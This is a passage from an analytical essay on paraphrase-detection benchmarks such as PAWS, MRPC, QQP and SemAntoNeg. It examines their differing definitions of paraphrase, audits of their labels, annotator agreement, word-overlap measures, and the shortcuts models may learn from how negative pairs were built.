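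The datasets fall at different points on this range, partly because their makers had different purposes. Quora wanted a single page for each logically distinct question, so QQP labels two questions as duplicates if they have the same intent, which can be a looser standard than mutual implication. For example, the copy of QQP on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, labels a question about the difference between a condo and a townhouse as a duplicate of one that also covers the similarities. That makes sense if one page can answer both. But it labels a question about the best places to visit in Dublin and one about the free places to visit there as non-duplicates.

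STS has the advantage of showing degrees of similarity. In the guidelines that Cer and colleagues reproduce, a score of 4, one below the top, allows unimportant details to differ. Their example is a pair of sentences about two boys playing video games, only one of which mentions that the boys are on a couch. A cut-off of 5 therefore defines paraphrase more strictly than a cut-off of 4. Because each published score is the average of five annotators' ratings, a single 4 keeps a pair below 5.

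| Standard | What it requires | A pair that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual implication (Nighojkar and Licato) | Each sentence follows from the other | "Treatment successful" / "The treatment was successful" |
| STS score of 5 | Complete equivalence | A bird bathing in the sink / a birdie washing itself in the water basin |
| QQP duplicate | The same intent | The most populous US state / the US state with the most people |
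| STS score of 4 | Equivalence except in unimportant details | Two boys playing video games, with and without the couch |
| MRPC | The same meaning "at a high level" | Charles Prince named as Mr Weill's successor, with and without the fact that he was a longtime confidant |
| Quasi-paraphrase (Bhagat and Hovy) | Approximately the same meaning | Google in talks to buy YouTube / Google bought YouTube |

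The order is rough, since the standards differ in kind as well as in strictness. PAWS probably belongs near the top. Zhang and colleagues asked raters for a yes or no, and the labels are strict about who did what to whom, but they allow some small differences. In one positive pair, a man moves to "New York City" in the first sentence and "New York" in the second.

In *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics*, Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues (2024) found no agreed definition of paraphrasing in the literature, and counted 25 tasks that fit under the name. One task is adapting a text for a new audience, so that a dollar for a pound of rice becomes a euro and a half for half a kilo. To estimate how much the datasets differ, they trained a classifier to assign sentence pairs to five of the tasks. It classified 63% of PAWS pairs as sentence simplification, compared with 39% of MRPC pairs. They warn that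 results from different datasets may not be comparable.

The warning is reasonable, but these percentages are weak support for it. The classifier had to choose one of the five tasks for every pair, and the totals show that it also sorted the pairs labelled as non-paraphrases. On a dataset made entirely of image captions, it classified only 16% of the pairs as captions. Gohsen and colleagues acknowledge that problem and argue that the datasets still clearly differ. The datasets do differ, but the classifier relied on features such as sentence length and grammar, so it mostly detected differences in the sentences rather than in what the raters counted as a paraphrase.

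### An audit of MRPC

MRPC is the best-documented case of a loose standard. Dolan and Brockett chose this standard deliberately, because requiring full entailment in both directions would have left them with pairs that were almost identical word for word. They describe most of their positive pairs as "mostly bidirectional entailments". Their example is a set of four sentences about scientists decoding the genome of the organism that causes sudden oak death. Only one mentions the tens of thousands of trees it has killed, and only one names the institute, but any two of the four would count as paraphrases.

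They also tried to make the task more precise by giving raters a checkbox for cases where one sentence fully entailed the other, but the raters then worked more slowly and agreed less. Most attempts to list grammatical differences that raters should ignore had the same effect.

Liu and Soh checked the resulting labels with a program that finds names, dates, amounts and similar items, which they call entities. Of the 3,900 pairs labelled as paraphrases, 3,016 (77%) had at least one inconsistent entity. In one such pair, a stock rises $2.11, or about 11 percent, to $21.51 in the first sentence, and PG&E shares jump $1.63, or 8 percent, to $21.03 in the second. The two sentences contain nine entities in total and share only "Friday" and "the New York Stock Exchange".

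The raters who approved that pair probably saw the same money tag in place of all four dollar amounts. Dolan and Brockett had replaced several kinds of entity with generic tags before showing the sentences to raters, so that "$10,000" became a tag for money and "Tuesday" a tag for a day. The raters' "yes" may have been reasonable for the sentences they saw, but Dolan and Brockett restored the original text for the released dataset, so a model gets the actual numbers with the same label.

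The 77% doesn't mean that 77% of the labels are wrong, even by a strict standard. For example, Dolan and Brockett told raters to treat a name and a later reference to it as equivalent, as with "SCC argued" and "The company also argued". An entity count could flag this pair because only one sentence contains "SCC", even though both may refer to the same company in context. The audit therefore shows that MRPC is loose more reliably than it shows how loose.

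MRPC also shows how easily researchers can overlook a dataset's definition of paraphrase when they reuse it. Nighojkar and Licato define paraphrase as mutual implication and list 2,753 MRPC training pairs and 1,147 test pairs as mutually implicative. The total of 3,900 is exactly the number of pairs that MRPC's raters called paraphrases under much looser instructions.

### Correcting the labels

Liu and Soh then made a corrected version of MRPC. Where two sentences differed only in a single quantity, such as an amount of money, a program copied the value from one sentence into the other. This repaired 476 pairs. They report relabeling 2,064 others as "non-paraphrase", but 3,016 minus 476 is 2,540, so they may have subtracted the 476 repaired pairs twice. By their count, the share of paraphrases in MRPC fell from 67% to about 32%.

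To find out whether this helped, they fine-tuned two sizes of DeBERTa, a newer variant of BERT, on each version and tested them on PAWS. The table gives the median F1 of five runs.

| Training data | DeBERTa-base | DeBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 92.0 | 94.3 |
| MRPC, original labels | 35.1 | 30.8 |
| MRPC, corrected | 50.8 | 55.2 |

The corrections raised the score by 16 points for the smaller model and 24 for the larger one. Liu and Soh take this as evidence that cleaner labels make models generalise better. They may be right, but the experiment is weaker evidence for this than the gains suggest.

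Liu and Soh don't state which kind of F1 they used. On PAWS, labeling every pair a paraphrase scores about 61 on ordinary F1 and about 31 on macro F1, so the larger model's 30.8 looks like the macro F1 of a model that labels nearly every pair a paraphrase. Labeling pairs by coin toss would score about 47 on ordinary F1 or 50 on macro F1. Whichever F1 they used, the models trained on the corrected data did only a little better than chance.

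Much of the gain could come from the new balance of labels. A model trained on data where only a third of pairs are paraphrases will tend to answer "no" more often, and that alone can move it from answering "yes" to every pair towards guessing at random. Changing the labels of 2,064 randomly chosen paraphrases would have been a useful control.

There is also little reason to expect the corrected labels to teach a model about word swaps. They penalise a pair when an entity in one sentence is missing from the other, but a swapped PAWS pair has the same entities in both sentences, in different places. So MRPC's loose definition can explain only part of the poor transfer to PAWS, and a lack of suitable examples probably explains much of the rest.

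### How far people agree

If "paraphrase" had one clear meaning, people should agree on labels even when a pair is difficult. Raw percentages are a poor way to check this, because two raters who both say "no" most of the time will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

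Michail and colleagues provide a good test because they collected pairs near the boundary between paraphrases and non-paraphrases. They took 338 STS pairs with scores between 4 and 5, now called STS-H, and had a semantics expert and a student label each pair independently. The two disagreed on 56 pairs, so they agreed on 83.4%. In the final labels, 32% of pairs are paraphrases. Two people who said "yes" at random to 32% of pairs would agree 0.32² + 0.68² ≈ 56% of the time, which gives a kappa of about (0.834 − 0.56) / 0.44 = 0.62, close to the published 0.63.

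The annotators then discussed their disagreements but couldn't settle 13 of them. Michail and colleagues labelled these "non-paraphrase", reasoning that it is easier to argue for a difference in meaning than to prove there is none. The rule is defensible, but another team could have chosen the opposite one.

The two annotators sometimes both rejected a pair with a perfect STS score of 5.0, and sometimes both accepted a pair with a lower score. One would expect them to agree with each other but disagree with the STS scores in this way if the definition of "paraphrase" had changed.

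PAWS's labels seem much clearer, but partly because of how agreement was measured. Individual raters agreed with the majority 95.8% of the time on the swapped Quora pairs and 97.5% on the swapped Wikipedia pairs. Unlike kappas, these percentages aren't corrected for chance agreement, and each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. PAWS had also already dropped the pairs on which raters split three to two, so agreement could not have been lower than 80%.

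The Quora figure is easier to compare if it is roughly converted from agreement with the majority to agreement between two raters. When raters split four to one, 80% of them match the majority, but two raters picked at random agree only 60% of the time. The shortfall from perfect agreement doubles from 20 to 40 points, so by the same conversion 95.8% becomes 91.6%. Chance agreement is again about 56%, so kappa is about 0.8, or about 0.7 with the dropped pairs put back.

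| Pairs | Raters per pair | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 2, plus a third for disagreements | 0.62 |
| STS-H | 2 | 0.63 |
| Bhagat and Hovy's test pairs | 2 | 0.66 |
| PAWS, Quora pairs before filtering | 5 | about 0.7 (calculated) |
| PAWS, Quora pairs after filtering | 5 | about 0.8 (calculated) |

Before filtering, people agreed about PAWS pairs only slightly more than about other paraphrases. Most of the extra agreement came from removing the pairs they found unclear. Definitions of "paraphrase" differ on these borderline pairs, so a PAWS score gives little information about which of them a model would count as paraphrases.

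### A changed definition or a missing ability

A fall in accuracy between two datasets can therefore mean that the model lacks an ability, or that it is applying a standard the new raters didn't share. A difference in standards can lower accuracy a lot by itself. Someone who understood every sentence in MRPC, but whose judgments exactly matched Liu and Soh's corrected labels, would disagree with at least 2,064 of the 5,801 original labels. They would score at most 64%, which is less than the 67% for always answering "yes".

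Differing definitions don't explain every failure. BERT's sharp drop in performance on PAWS after training on QQP showed a missing ability, because it involved pairs that none of the definitions above would accept as paraphrases, like the one about a bad person becoming good.

The most direct way to separate the two explanations is to relabel the test pairs by the standard the model learned, without changing the model or the sentences. If its accuracy recovers, the difference in definitions was the problem. Changing the training labels is less informative because it also changes what the model learns. When Michail and colleagues replaced the PAWS training labels with a language model's answers, transfer got worse. This makes bad PAWS labels an unlikely cause but doesn't rule out a difference in standards.

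Examining a model's errors is an easier way to check whether it applies a different standard from the test. A strict model's errors on a loosely labelled test should mostly be rejections of pairs the raters accepted, where one sentence has an extra detail or a different number. If it also fails on "Pat loves Chris" and "Chris is loved by Pat", strictness can't explain that error. When the standards differ only in strictness, the model should still rank the pairs well, and moving its cut-off should recover most of the lost accuracy. With a prompted model, one can try something similar by asking for a stricter or looser notion of paraphrase.

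Different definitions of "paraphrase" probably explain only part of why the RoBERTa model scored 93.6% on PAWS but 63.6% on Quora questions. For the definition alone to explain that drop, the two standards would have to disagree on roughly a third of the Quora pairs. They do disagree on pairs like the condo question, but a third seems far too many when both reject most changes of topic and accept most simple rewordings. The model was probably also bad at judging pairs unlike the ones it had trained on.

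## Which kinds of sentence pair a word-swap test leaves out

Liu and Soh propose two measures of how much the sentences in a pair differ, one for vocabulary and one for word order. These measures can help test premise 2, which holds only if PAWS either covers the ways sentences agree and differ or tests a skill that carries over to the pairs it leaves out.

### Measuring changes in words and word order

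Lexical deviation is the share of words that the two sentences don't have in common:

lexical deviation = 1 − (number of shared words / number of distinct words in the two sentences together)

Capital letters and word endings don't matter, so "met" and "meet" count as one word. A value of 0 means the sentences use exactly the same words, and 1 means they share none.

Word position deviation is the average distance that the shared words move. To compute it, number the words of each sentence from 0 and divide each number by the number of the last word, so that every sentence runs from 0 to 1. Then:

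word position deviation = (1 / number of shared words) × sum of |position in sentence 1 − position in sentence 2|

The sum runs over the shared words. (If a word occurs more than once, the full definition matches each occurrence with the nearest one in the other sentence and averages the distances.)

"Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same six words, so their lexical deviation is 0. "Flights" and "from" don't move. "New" and "York" each move two of a possible five places (0.4), "to" moves one (0.2) and "Florida" moves three (0.6). The word position deviation is the average over all six words, 1.6 / 6 ≈ 0.27.

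Liu and Soh give the example pair "Yesterday, Bob met Tom at the store" and "Tom met Bob yesterday while they were at the store." The sentences share seven of their ten distinct words, so their lexical deviation is 0.3.

| Pair | Paraphrase? | Lexical deviation | Word position deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York to Florida / Florida to New York | No | 0 | 0.27 |
| From New York to Florida / to Florida from NYC | Yes | 0.43 | 0.40 |
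| Bob met Tom / Tom met Bob | Yes | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Avoid procrastination / Stop postponing what you seek to do | Yes | 1 | Undefined (no shared words) |

Neither measure predicts whether two sentences are paraphrases. The two flight descriptions that mean the same thing differ more on both measures than the two that describe opposite journeys. Swapping "Bob" and "Tom" doesn't change the meaning, because if Bob met Tom then Tom met Bob.

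Applied to whole datasets, the measures show that PAWS has almost no lexical variation, which follows from how Zhang and colleagues built it. More surprisingly, shared words move slightly less on average in PAWS than in MRPC, which was not designed to test word order, though they move only a little in both. This is probably because a swap moves very few words. If two words five places apart are swapped in a 20-word sentence, the word position deviation is only about 0.03, even when the meaning reverses. PAWS therefore tests whether a model notices small changes in word order that matter, and it has few pairs in which one sentence is a complete rewrite of the other.

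Two later papers measured how similar the wording is in PAWS paraphrases. In *Testing Paraphrase Models on Recognising Sentence Pairs*, Peng, Weir and Weeds (2023) divided shared words by all words for some of the paraphrases. Subtracting their figures from one gives a lexical deviation of about 0.17 for a sample of Wikipedia pairs and 0.05 for Quora pairs. In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) compared word counts instead and found an average similarity of 0.9 for PAWS paraphrases, against 0.4 for a set of paraphrases written by ChatGPT.

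MRPC has much higher lexical deviation than PAWS, but Liu and Soh traced this to the mismatched names and figures they found in their audit. Adding MRPC to an evaluation would therefore fill less of the gap than its lexical deviation suggests.

### The missing half

Sorting pairs by label and by overlap gives four kinds.

| | Nearly the same words | Mostly different words |
|---|---|---|
| **Paraphrase** | The team toured Australia in 1953 / In 1953, the team toured Australia | Avoid procrastination / Stop postponing what you seek to do |
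| **Non-paraphrase** | Can a bad person become good? / Can a good person become bad? | Avoid procrastination / The team toured Australia in 1953 |

PAWS tests only the left-hand column. The top right cell contains hard positives, which a model can't recognise by matching words. The bottom right cell contains easy negatives, which are worth testing even though they look simple, because Michail and colleagues' fine-tuned models labelled many plainly different sentences as paraphrases.

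Word-swap tests also leave out some pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning. Li and colleagues built a program that converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes the graph, and turns it back into a sentence. The program can negate something, swap two roles, delete a detail, replace a word with its opposite, or replace a word with a more general one, as when "penguins can't fly" becomes "birds can't fly". All five changes usually leave most of the words in place. Two annotators checked 200 of the results and found that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them. Only role swapping closely resembles how PAWS's negative pairs were made.

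### A test that is adversarial in the opposite direction

Nighojkar and Licato designed the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task to collect hard positives. They showed paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a sentence and asked for another with the same meaning that was "as structurally different as possible". They warned that simply substituting a synonym would probably not be enough. Workers could revise a sentence and check its value before submitting it. The payment in dollars was:

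reward = m / (1 + e^(5b))²

Here m is 1 if a language model classifies each sentence as following from the other, and 0 if not. The b is the BLEURT score, a neural network's rating of how similar two sentences are, which usually lies between −2.2 and 1.1. Workers earned 25 cents for an equivalent sentence with a BLEURT of 0, and 99 cents for one with a BLEURT of −1. At 0.5 the formula gives about half a cent, and above that workers got nothing.

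The dataset includes every sentence that a worker checked, even the failures, for a total of 5,007 pairs. The language model classified 3,232 of them as equivalent, and 2,659 of those also had a BLEURT score low enough to pass. The negative pairs are thus mostly failed attempts at a paraphrase, such as "You're crying" and "I did not cry", and are closer in topic than randomly chosen sentences.

Nighojkar and Licato scored models by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the answers correlate with the labels:

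MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones, respectively. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing averages 0. The invented model in the first section, with 82% accuracy, would score 0.63.

They trained RoBERTa-base on pairs of Twitter posts that linked to the same web page. On the full human-written set, the model had an MCC of 0.222 and an F1 of 74.6%, which is lower than the 78.4% F1 for always answering "yes". They then added adversarial pairs to the training data, some from the workers and some from a language model that they had trained on the same reward. The table gives scores on a test split of the human-written set.

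| RoBERTa's training data | Adversarial pairs added | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter pairs only | 0 | 0.218 |
| With human-written pairs | 3,746 | 0.440 |
| With machine-written pairs | about 138,000 | 0.437 |
| With both | about 142,000 | 0.525 |

The human-written pairs helped as much as a set of machine-written pairs 37 times as large. This is a reason to value variety over volume in training data, though the human-written pairs may also have helped because they resembled the test pairs more closely.

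The first score is poor mostly because the model was weak to begin with, not because of the adversarial wording. Its MCC on MRPC's test pairs was only 0.358. None of these models was trained on PAWS. The experiment therefore shows that a paraphrase detector can fail on hard positives, but not how a model with a high PAWS score would do on them.

The labels have problems too. A version of RoBERTa-large trained to recognise entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) determined m, and no human checked its output. It classified "Break a leg!" and "Fracture a leg!" as equivalent, so a detector that recognises the idiom and correctly rejects the pair is marked wrong. The same model labelled the training pairs, so some of the rise to 0.525 may come from learning its labelling patterns.

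BLEURT is also an imperfect measure of how different two sentences are. One worker turned "Treatment successful" into a full sentence by adding "the" and "was", and earned about 97 cents for a BLEURT score of −0.871. The worker also misspelled "successful", which may have lowered the score.

Even with better labels, this test would complement PAWS, not replace it. A model that relies on shared words accepts too many PAWS pairs as paraphrases and rejects too many hard positives. Raising its threshold for accepting a pair would improve its accuracy on word-swapped negatives but make it miss more hard positives, so a model can improve on both only by comparing meanings better.

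### Extra facts

Peng and colleagues studied partial paraphrases, their term for sentence pairs that share much but not all of their meaning. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on QQP and both parts of PAWS together. The models scored 92.3% and 94.1% on PAWS-Wiki, so this experiment is close to a direct test of premise 2.

GPT-2, an early text generator, was given the first sentence of each positive pair in the PAWS test data, followed by the word "and", and wrote a continuation. For example, it continued a sentence about a man's birth in New York by adding that he was raised in Baltimore. The second sentence stayed the same, so the two were no longer exact paraphrases.

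Both models recognised the original pairs almost perfectly. With five added words, their accuracy fell sharply because they kept answering "yes". It recovered substantially only with 20 or more added words. Training on PAWS doesn't teach models to distinguish a paraphrase from a sentence with added content, because its filters keep the content of each pair nearly the same.

The failure may be partly due to a difference in standards, though, because QQP, which supplied most of the training pairs here, has a looser standard for paraphrase than PAWS. But a model that had adopted PAWS's standard should have rejected many of the pairs in which GPT-2 added a new fact.

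Peng and colleagues also made one, two or three successive word swaps in a sentence and compared each result with the original sentence. Accuracy again fell sharply after one swap and recovered after two. This result is more worrying for premise 2, because one swap is very close to what PAWS tests. But some of the labels may be wrong, because a program made the swaps, and swapping two items in a list, for instance, can leave the meaning unchanged.

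They then tested whether the models at least gave the true paraphrase a higher score than each of the three swapped versions. RoBERTa ranked it first in 85% of the Wikipedia groups and BERT in 78%, where random ranking would give 25%. The models' scores therefore partly distinguished true paraphrases from swapped versions even where their yes-or-no answers were poor, but in a substantial minority of groups a sentence with a different meaning still scored highest.

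### Negation and opposites

A negation can change a meaning completely while adding only one word, and replacing a word with its opposite can do the same. If a sentence undergoes both changes, the meaning usually comes back. Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann (2022), in *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases*, built a test called SemAntoNeg on this fact. For the sentence "I'm guilty", a model has to pick the paraphrase from three options:

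| Option | Same meaning? | Lexical deviation from "I'm guilty" |
|---|---|---|
| I'm not guilty | No | 0.25 |
| I'm innocent | No | 0.50 |
| I'm not innocent | Yes | 0.60 |

In each item, the right answer shares the smallest proportion of words with the original, so a model that picks the option with the most overlap is always wrong. The item combines a hard positive with hard negatives, which PAWS never does.

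To make the test, Vahtola and colleagues searched a corpus of film and television subtitles for sentences with "not" and an adjective, then looked up each adjective's opposite in a dictionary database. They corrected or removed bad results by hand, which left 788 sets of four sentences. They used each sentence in turn as the question, giving 3,152 items.

They tested 114 publicly available embedding models. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sentence, and the model's choice is the option whose embedding is most similar to the original sentence's. Random guessing would be correct 33.3% of the time.

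| What the models trained for | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| General use | 1.9% | 81.2% |
| Paraphrase detection | 0.03% | 79.9% |
| Rating similarity (STS) | 58.7% | 83.3% |
| Entailment | 66.6% | 93.6% |

The low scores are far below chance, so those models were systematically choosing wrong answers. The worst paraphrase models nearly always picked the sentence that differed only by a "not". Vahtola and colleagues suggest that paraphrase datasets emphasise synonyms, while entailment datasets contain more negation. If so, a model's abilities depend heavily on which changes its training pairs included, even when the training task is called paraphrase detection.

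The best models' remaining errors are weak evidence about their ability. Twelve of the best models shared 105 errors, and 70 of these involved treating "possible" and "actual" as opposites, though the two words are rarely opposites in these sentences.

Later embedding models had similar trouble. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives an example in which human raters scored the similarity of "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96 out of 1. Eight of the nine models in the example rated the first sentence as more similar to its negation than to the second sentence, and the ninth rated the two equally. Across STS pairs with human ratings between 0.8 and 1, the models ranked the negation above the near-paraphrase about 23% of the time.

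The embeddings may still contain information about negation. Cao improved the results considerably, without retraining the models, by giving more weight to the numbers in each embedding that best separated paraphrases from negations. Cao also argues that topic matters more than negation for some uses, such as search. So a similarity score can be good for its intended purpose and still be a poor way to detect paraphrases.

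*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead fine-tunes embedding models on examples of negation and hedging written by a large language model. Its results, like those of the adversarial task, suggest that the variety of the examples matters more than their number.

### Counting the types of paraphrase

A list of paraphrase types makes it easier to judge what a test covers. In *Paraphrase Types for Generation and Detection*, Wahle, Gipp and Ruas (2023) used a corpus in which annotators had marked the changes in MRPC sentence pairs, sorted into 26 types. Some types occur far more often than others.

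| Type of change | Number in the corpus |
|---|---|
| Adding or deleting words | 4,733 |
| Replacing a word with one that means the same in that context | 4,138 |
| Changing the order | 857 |
| Switching between active and passive, and similar changes | 161 |
| Leaving out words that the reader can infer | 65 |
| Switching a negation | 20 |
| Replacing a word with its opposite while preserving the meaning | 19 |

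Changing the order is the type closest to PAWS's focus, though PAWS also has some single-word replacements.

The list also shows that ordinary datasets have gaps. A model could get every example in the bottom two rows wrong with almost no effect on its MRPC score, although SemAntoNeg consists largely of such changes. Testing on both MRPC and PAWS would cover more kinds of sentence pair than testing on PAWS alone, but still not all of them.

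Wahle gives further examples of pairs that are hard to produce by slightly editing a sentence. "He kicked the bucket" can mean "He died", but the sentences share only "he". "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, but at a dinner table it makes the same request as "Please pass me the salt". The bucket pair scores about 0.35 on the similarity measure that Zhang and colleagues used to filter back-translations, far below the 0.9 they required.

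Wahle and colleagues also tested whether models could identify the types of change in a pair. DeBERTa scored 83.0% at deciding whether a pair was a paraphrase and 65.0% at naming the types of change. A fine-tuned ChatGPT-3.5 scored 90.4% and 76.8% on the same two tasks. Wahle and colleagues conclude that models that can detect paraphrases often don't understand which linguistic changes are involved.

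The scores don't support so strong a conclusion. Naming a paraphrase type means choosing from 26 options, while the yes-or-no question has only two, so lower scores are expected. People can also recognise a paraphrase without knowing the linguistic term for it, and the study had no human baseline for naming types. The typology is more useful for reporting a detector's accuracy separately for each type of change, which would reveal failures that a total score doesn't show.

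### Whether solving hard pairs implies solving easy ones

A defender of premise 2 can accept all these gaps and still argue that a model that solves the hard pairs can also solve the easier ones.

The reply holds when the easier pairs require only skills that the harder ones also require. For example, a model that notices two swapped names in a 25-word sentence should notice them in an eight-word one. The reply would also hold if a model could solve a word-swap pair only by working out the full meaning of both sentences, since it could then compare any two sentences it understood.

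But a program could solve most word-swap pairs by matching identical words across the two sentences and checking whether each has the same role in both. It could detect that "New York" and "Florida" had changed places without using the meaning of either name. It would be useless on the "Avoid procrastination" pair, which has no identical words to match. No one has shown that fine-tuned models work exactly like this, but a high PAWS score doesn't rule it out.

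SemAntoNeg has the same limitation. Vahtola and colleagues acknowledge that a simple set of rules could solve it, even though many neural networks did poorly on it.

Some direct evidence supports the reply, and some counts against it. In support, Peng and colleagues reworded one sentence of each true paraphrase in their Quora ranking test by translating it into German and back. This lowered the average word overlap from 95% to 60%, while the swapped versions kept all their words. The share of groups in which RoBERTa ranked the true paraphrase first fell only from 76% to 73%, and BERT's share fell from 70% to 65%, while one embedding model's fell from 67% to 5%. So fine-tuning on QQP and PAWS together produced a skill that survived a moderate change of vocabulary.

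That test had only 63 groups, though, so RoBERTa's drop amounts to two groups and BERT's to three. An overlap of 60% is still far from zero. The models had also trained on hundreds of thousands of ordinary Quora pairs, many with different wording, so PAWS may not be the reason they did well.

Vahtola and colleagues, however, point to a version of BERT-large trained on entailment. It scored 87.4% on SemAntoNeg, well above most paraphrase models, but 75.9% on MRPC, where always answering "yes" gets about 66% and the best fine-tuned models exceed 90%. It didn't do comparably well on MRPC even though MRPC looked like the easier test. MRPC's loose labels probably explain some of the gap, since the models that exceeded 90% had trained on those labels.

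Wahle's thesis reports a similar unevenness in how well ChatGPT writes paraphrases. When researchers asked it to make one specific type of change, people judged it successful 82% of the time for changes of order but only 38% of the time for changes to how clauses nest. Writing a paraphrase is a different task from detecting one, but the result shows that a model can handle word order well and still be weak at other kinds of rewording.

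The reply is therefore most plausible for a model that has never trained on word-swap pairs. A model fine-tuned on PAWS may well be using a narrow matching rule, and ruling that out requires testing the same model on hard positives and easy negatives.

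## How the choice of non-paraphrases limits what a model learns

A classifier learns whatever separates the positive pairs in its training data from the negative ones. If the negatives all fail to be paraphrases for the same reason, a model can score well by detecting only that kind of failure. Premise 3 requires more than this, so it matters what the negatives in PAWS have in common besides a difference in meaning.

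### How well the method predicts the label

A program made most of the non-paraphrases by swapping words, while most of the paraphrases came from back-translation. In the Wikipedia pairs that Zhang and colleagues collected, the method used to make a pair closely predicts whether raters judged it a paraphrase.

| Method | Paraphrases | Non-paraphrases | Accuracy of guessing from the method |
|---|---|---|---|
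| Word swap | 5,725 | 41,565 | 87.9% |
| Back-translation | 25,521 | 1,376 | 94.9% |
| Both together | 31,246 | 42,941 | 90.4% |

Someone who knew only which method had produced a pair, and always guessed "non-paraphrase" for swaps and "paraphrase" for back-translations, would be right 90.4% of the time. This is arithmetic on the published counts and not a baseline that anyone measured. (BERT's accuracy on PAWS-Wiki is also 90.4%, but that is a coincidence.)

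The counts also describe the pairs before Zhang and colleagues filtered and recombined them. Filtering probably strengthened the link a little, since 12.1% of all the swapped Wikipedia pairs were paraphrases, compared with 9.6% of the filtered ones that became extra training data.

Recombining the pairs made a bigger difference, because it matched swapped sentences with back-translations of the same original. Apart from small corrections, a swapped sentence has the same words as its original, so both share the same number of words with the back-translation. But the original and the back-translation are usually paraphrases, while the swapped sentence and the back-translation usually aren't. At most 13,250 of the 65,401 pairs in PAWS-Wiki can be plain swaps, because the other swapped pairs had no back-translation. At least 21,800 of the roughly 36,500 negatives are therefore recombined pairs,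 which a model can't tell from the positives by counting words. Zhang and colleagues also randomised the order of the sentences in each pair to hide the original.

A model could still use a subtler shortcut. Pairs that contain a swapped sentence are nearly all negatives, and the rest are nearly all positives, so a model that could recognise swapped sentences on sight would be right about nine times in ten without comparing the two sentences in a pair.

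Some swapped sentences are probably recognisable as swapped. In a PAWS pair that Zhou and colleagues reproduce, one sentence is "Emma Townshend is represented by David Godwin at DGA Associates" and the other begins "David David Godwin is represented", where the doubled name is a sign of machine editing. Swapped Wikipedia sentences also tend to be false, and BERT's pretraining data included Wikipedia, so BERT might assign a higher probability to the true version. But the fluency filter and human corrections removed the most obvious signs, and it is unclear how many are left.

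The experiments with machine-labelled pairs are relevant here but not conclusive. Training first on the 656,000 pairs labelled only by how they were generated helped most of Zhang and colleagues' models, with a large gain for the BiLSTM version of DecAtt, from 68.6% to 88.8%.

The two models that are largely insensitive to word order, however, did not improve. The bag-of-words model went from 55.8% to 55.6%, and plain DecAtt went from 57.1% to 55.8%, which is the score for always answering "no". If the method left clues in the choice of words, 656,000 examples should have been enough for these models to learn some of them.

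The bag-of-words result is a bit weaker than it looks, because the model labels a pair as a paraphrase when the two sentences are similar enough. It can't easily learn the reverse rule, that a pair with exactly the same words is probably a swap and therefore not a paraphrase. The model's area under the precision-recall curve was 41.1%, slightly below the 44% that a random ranking would get, which faintly suggests that the reverse rule would have worked.

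The other models' gains are compatible with both explanations, since labels that are about 90% right are useful both to a model that compares meanings and to one that detects swaps. A better test would score models separately on the pairs where the method suggests the wrong label, which are the swaps that kept their meaning and the back-translations that lost it. A model that had learned to infer labels from the method would get most of these wrong. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a breakdown. Another check would be to hide one of the two sentences from the model.

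### Identical sentences

Zhang and colleagues had to keep the roughly 8% of PAWS training pairs that consist of a sentence and its exact copy, because a model trained without them would have given identical sentences a low similarity score.

Most pairs with exactly the same words are word swaps, and therefore non-paraphrases. A model can learn from them that sentences with the same words differ in meaning, and nothing teaches it that identical sentences are an exception unless the training data contains some. If all the identical pairs count as paraphrases, they make up nearly a fifth of the positive training pairs, but they teach the model only what a simple string comparison could do.

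Chen, Ji and Evans (2020), in *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic*, found that the problem isn't unique to PAWS. They fine-tuned BERT on several datasets and counted how often it classified a sentence as not being a paraphrase of itself. They also counted how often its answer changed when they reversed the order of the sentences in ordinary pairs. The order shouldn't affect the answer, because if one sentence is a paraphrase of another, the reverse is also true.

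Finally, for each pair in a dataset, they checked whether the second sentence got a higher paraphrase score than a copy of the first sentence did. All figures are percentages.

| Training data and test data | Identical pairs rejected | Answers changed by reversing the order | Paraphrases scored above a copy | Non-paraphrases scored above a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP, tested on QQP | 2.40 | 3.70 | 30.51 | 0.97 |
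| QQP, tested on PAWS-QQP | 7.36 | 2.66 | 41.88 | 43.21 |
| QQP and PAWS-QQP, tested on both | 0.54 | 4.0 | 21.27 | 0.41 |
| MRPC | 0 | 8.46 | 4.18 | 0 |
| Twitter posts that share a link | 0 | 7.08 | 1.76 | 0.03 |

Chen and colleagues say the last two columns show that a model may score randomly selected sentences above identical ones. That wording makes the result sound worse than it is, because the "random" sentences are the datasets' own pairs, and on QQP most of the pairs that outscored the copies were true paraphrases. If a copy and a good paraphrase both score near the maximum, it hardly matters which scores slightly higher.

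The 43.21% is more serious. BERT trained on QQP scored a word-swapped non-paraphrase higher than an exact copy almost half the time, so it barely distinguished the two. Adding PAWS-QQP to the training data reduced the figure to 0.41%, but that result combines both datasets, and PAWS-QQP is such a small part of the total that the result doesn't show how the model did on swapped pairs.

Chen and colleagues suggest that models rejected fewer identical pairs after training on PAWS because its pairs have high lexical overlap. A simpler explanation is that the PAWS training data still contains identical pairs. When the team added identical pairs to QQP without any PAWS data, BERT recognised every identical pair in the test as a paraphrase.

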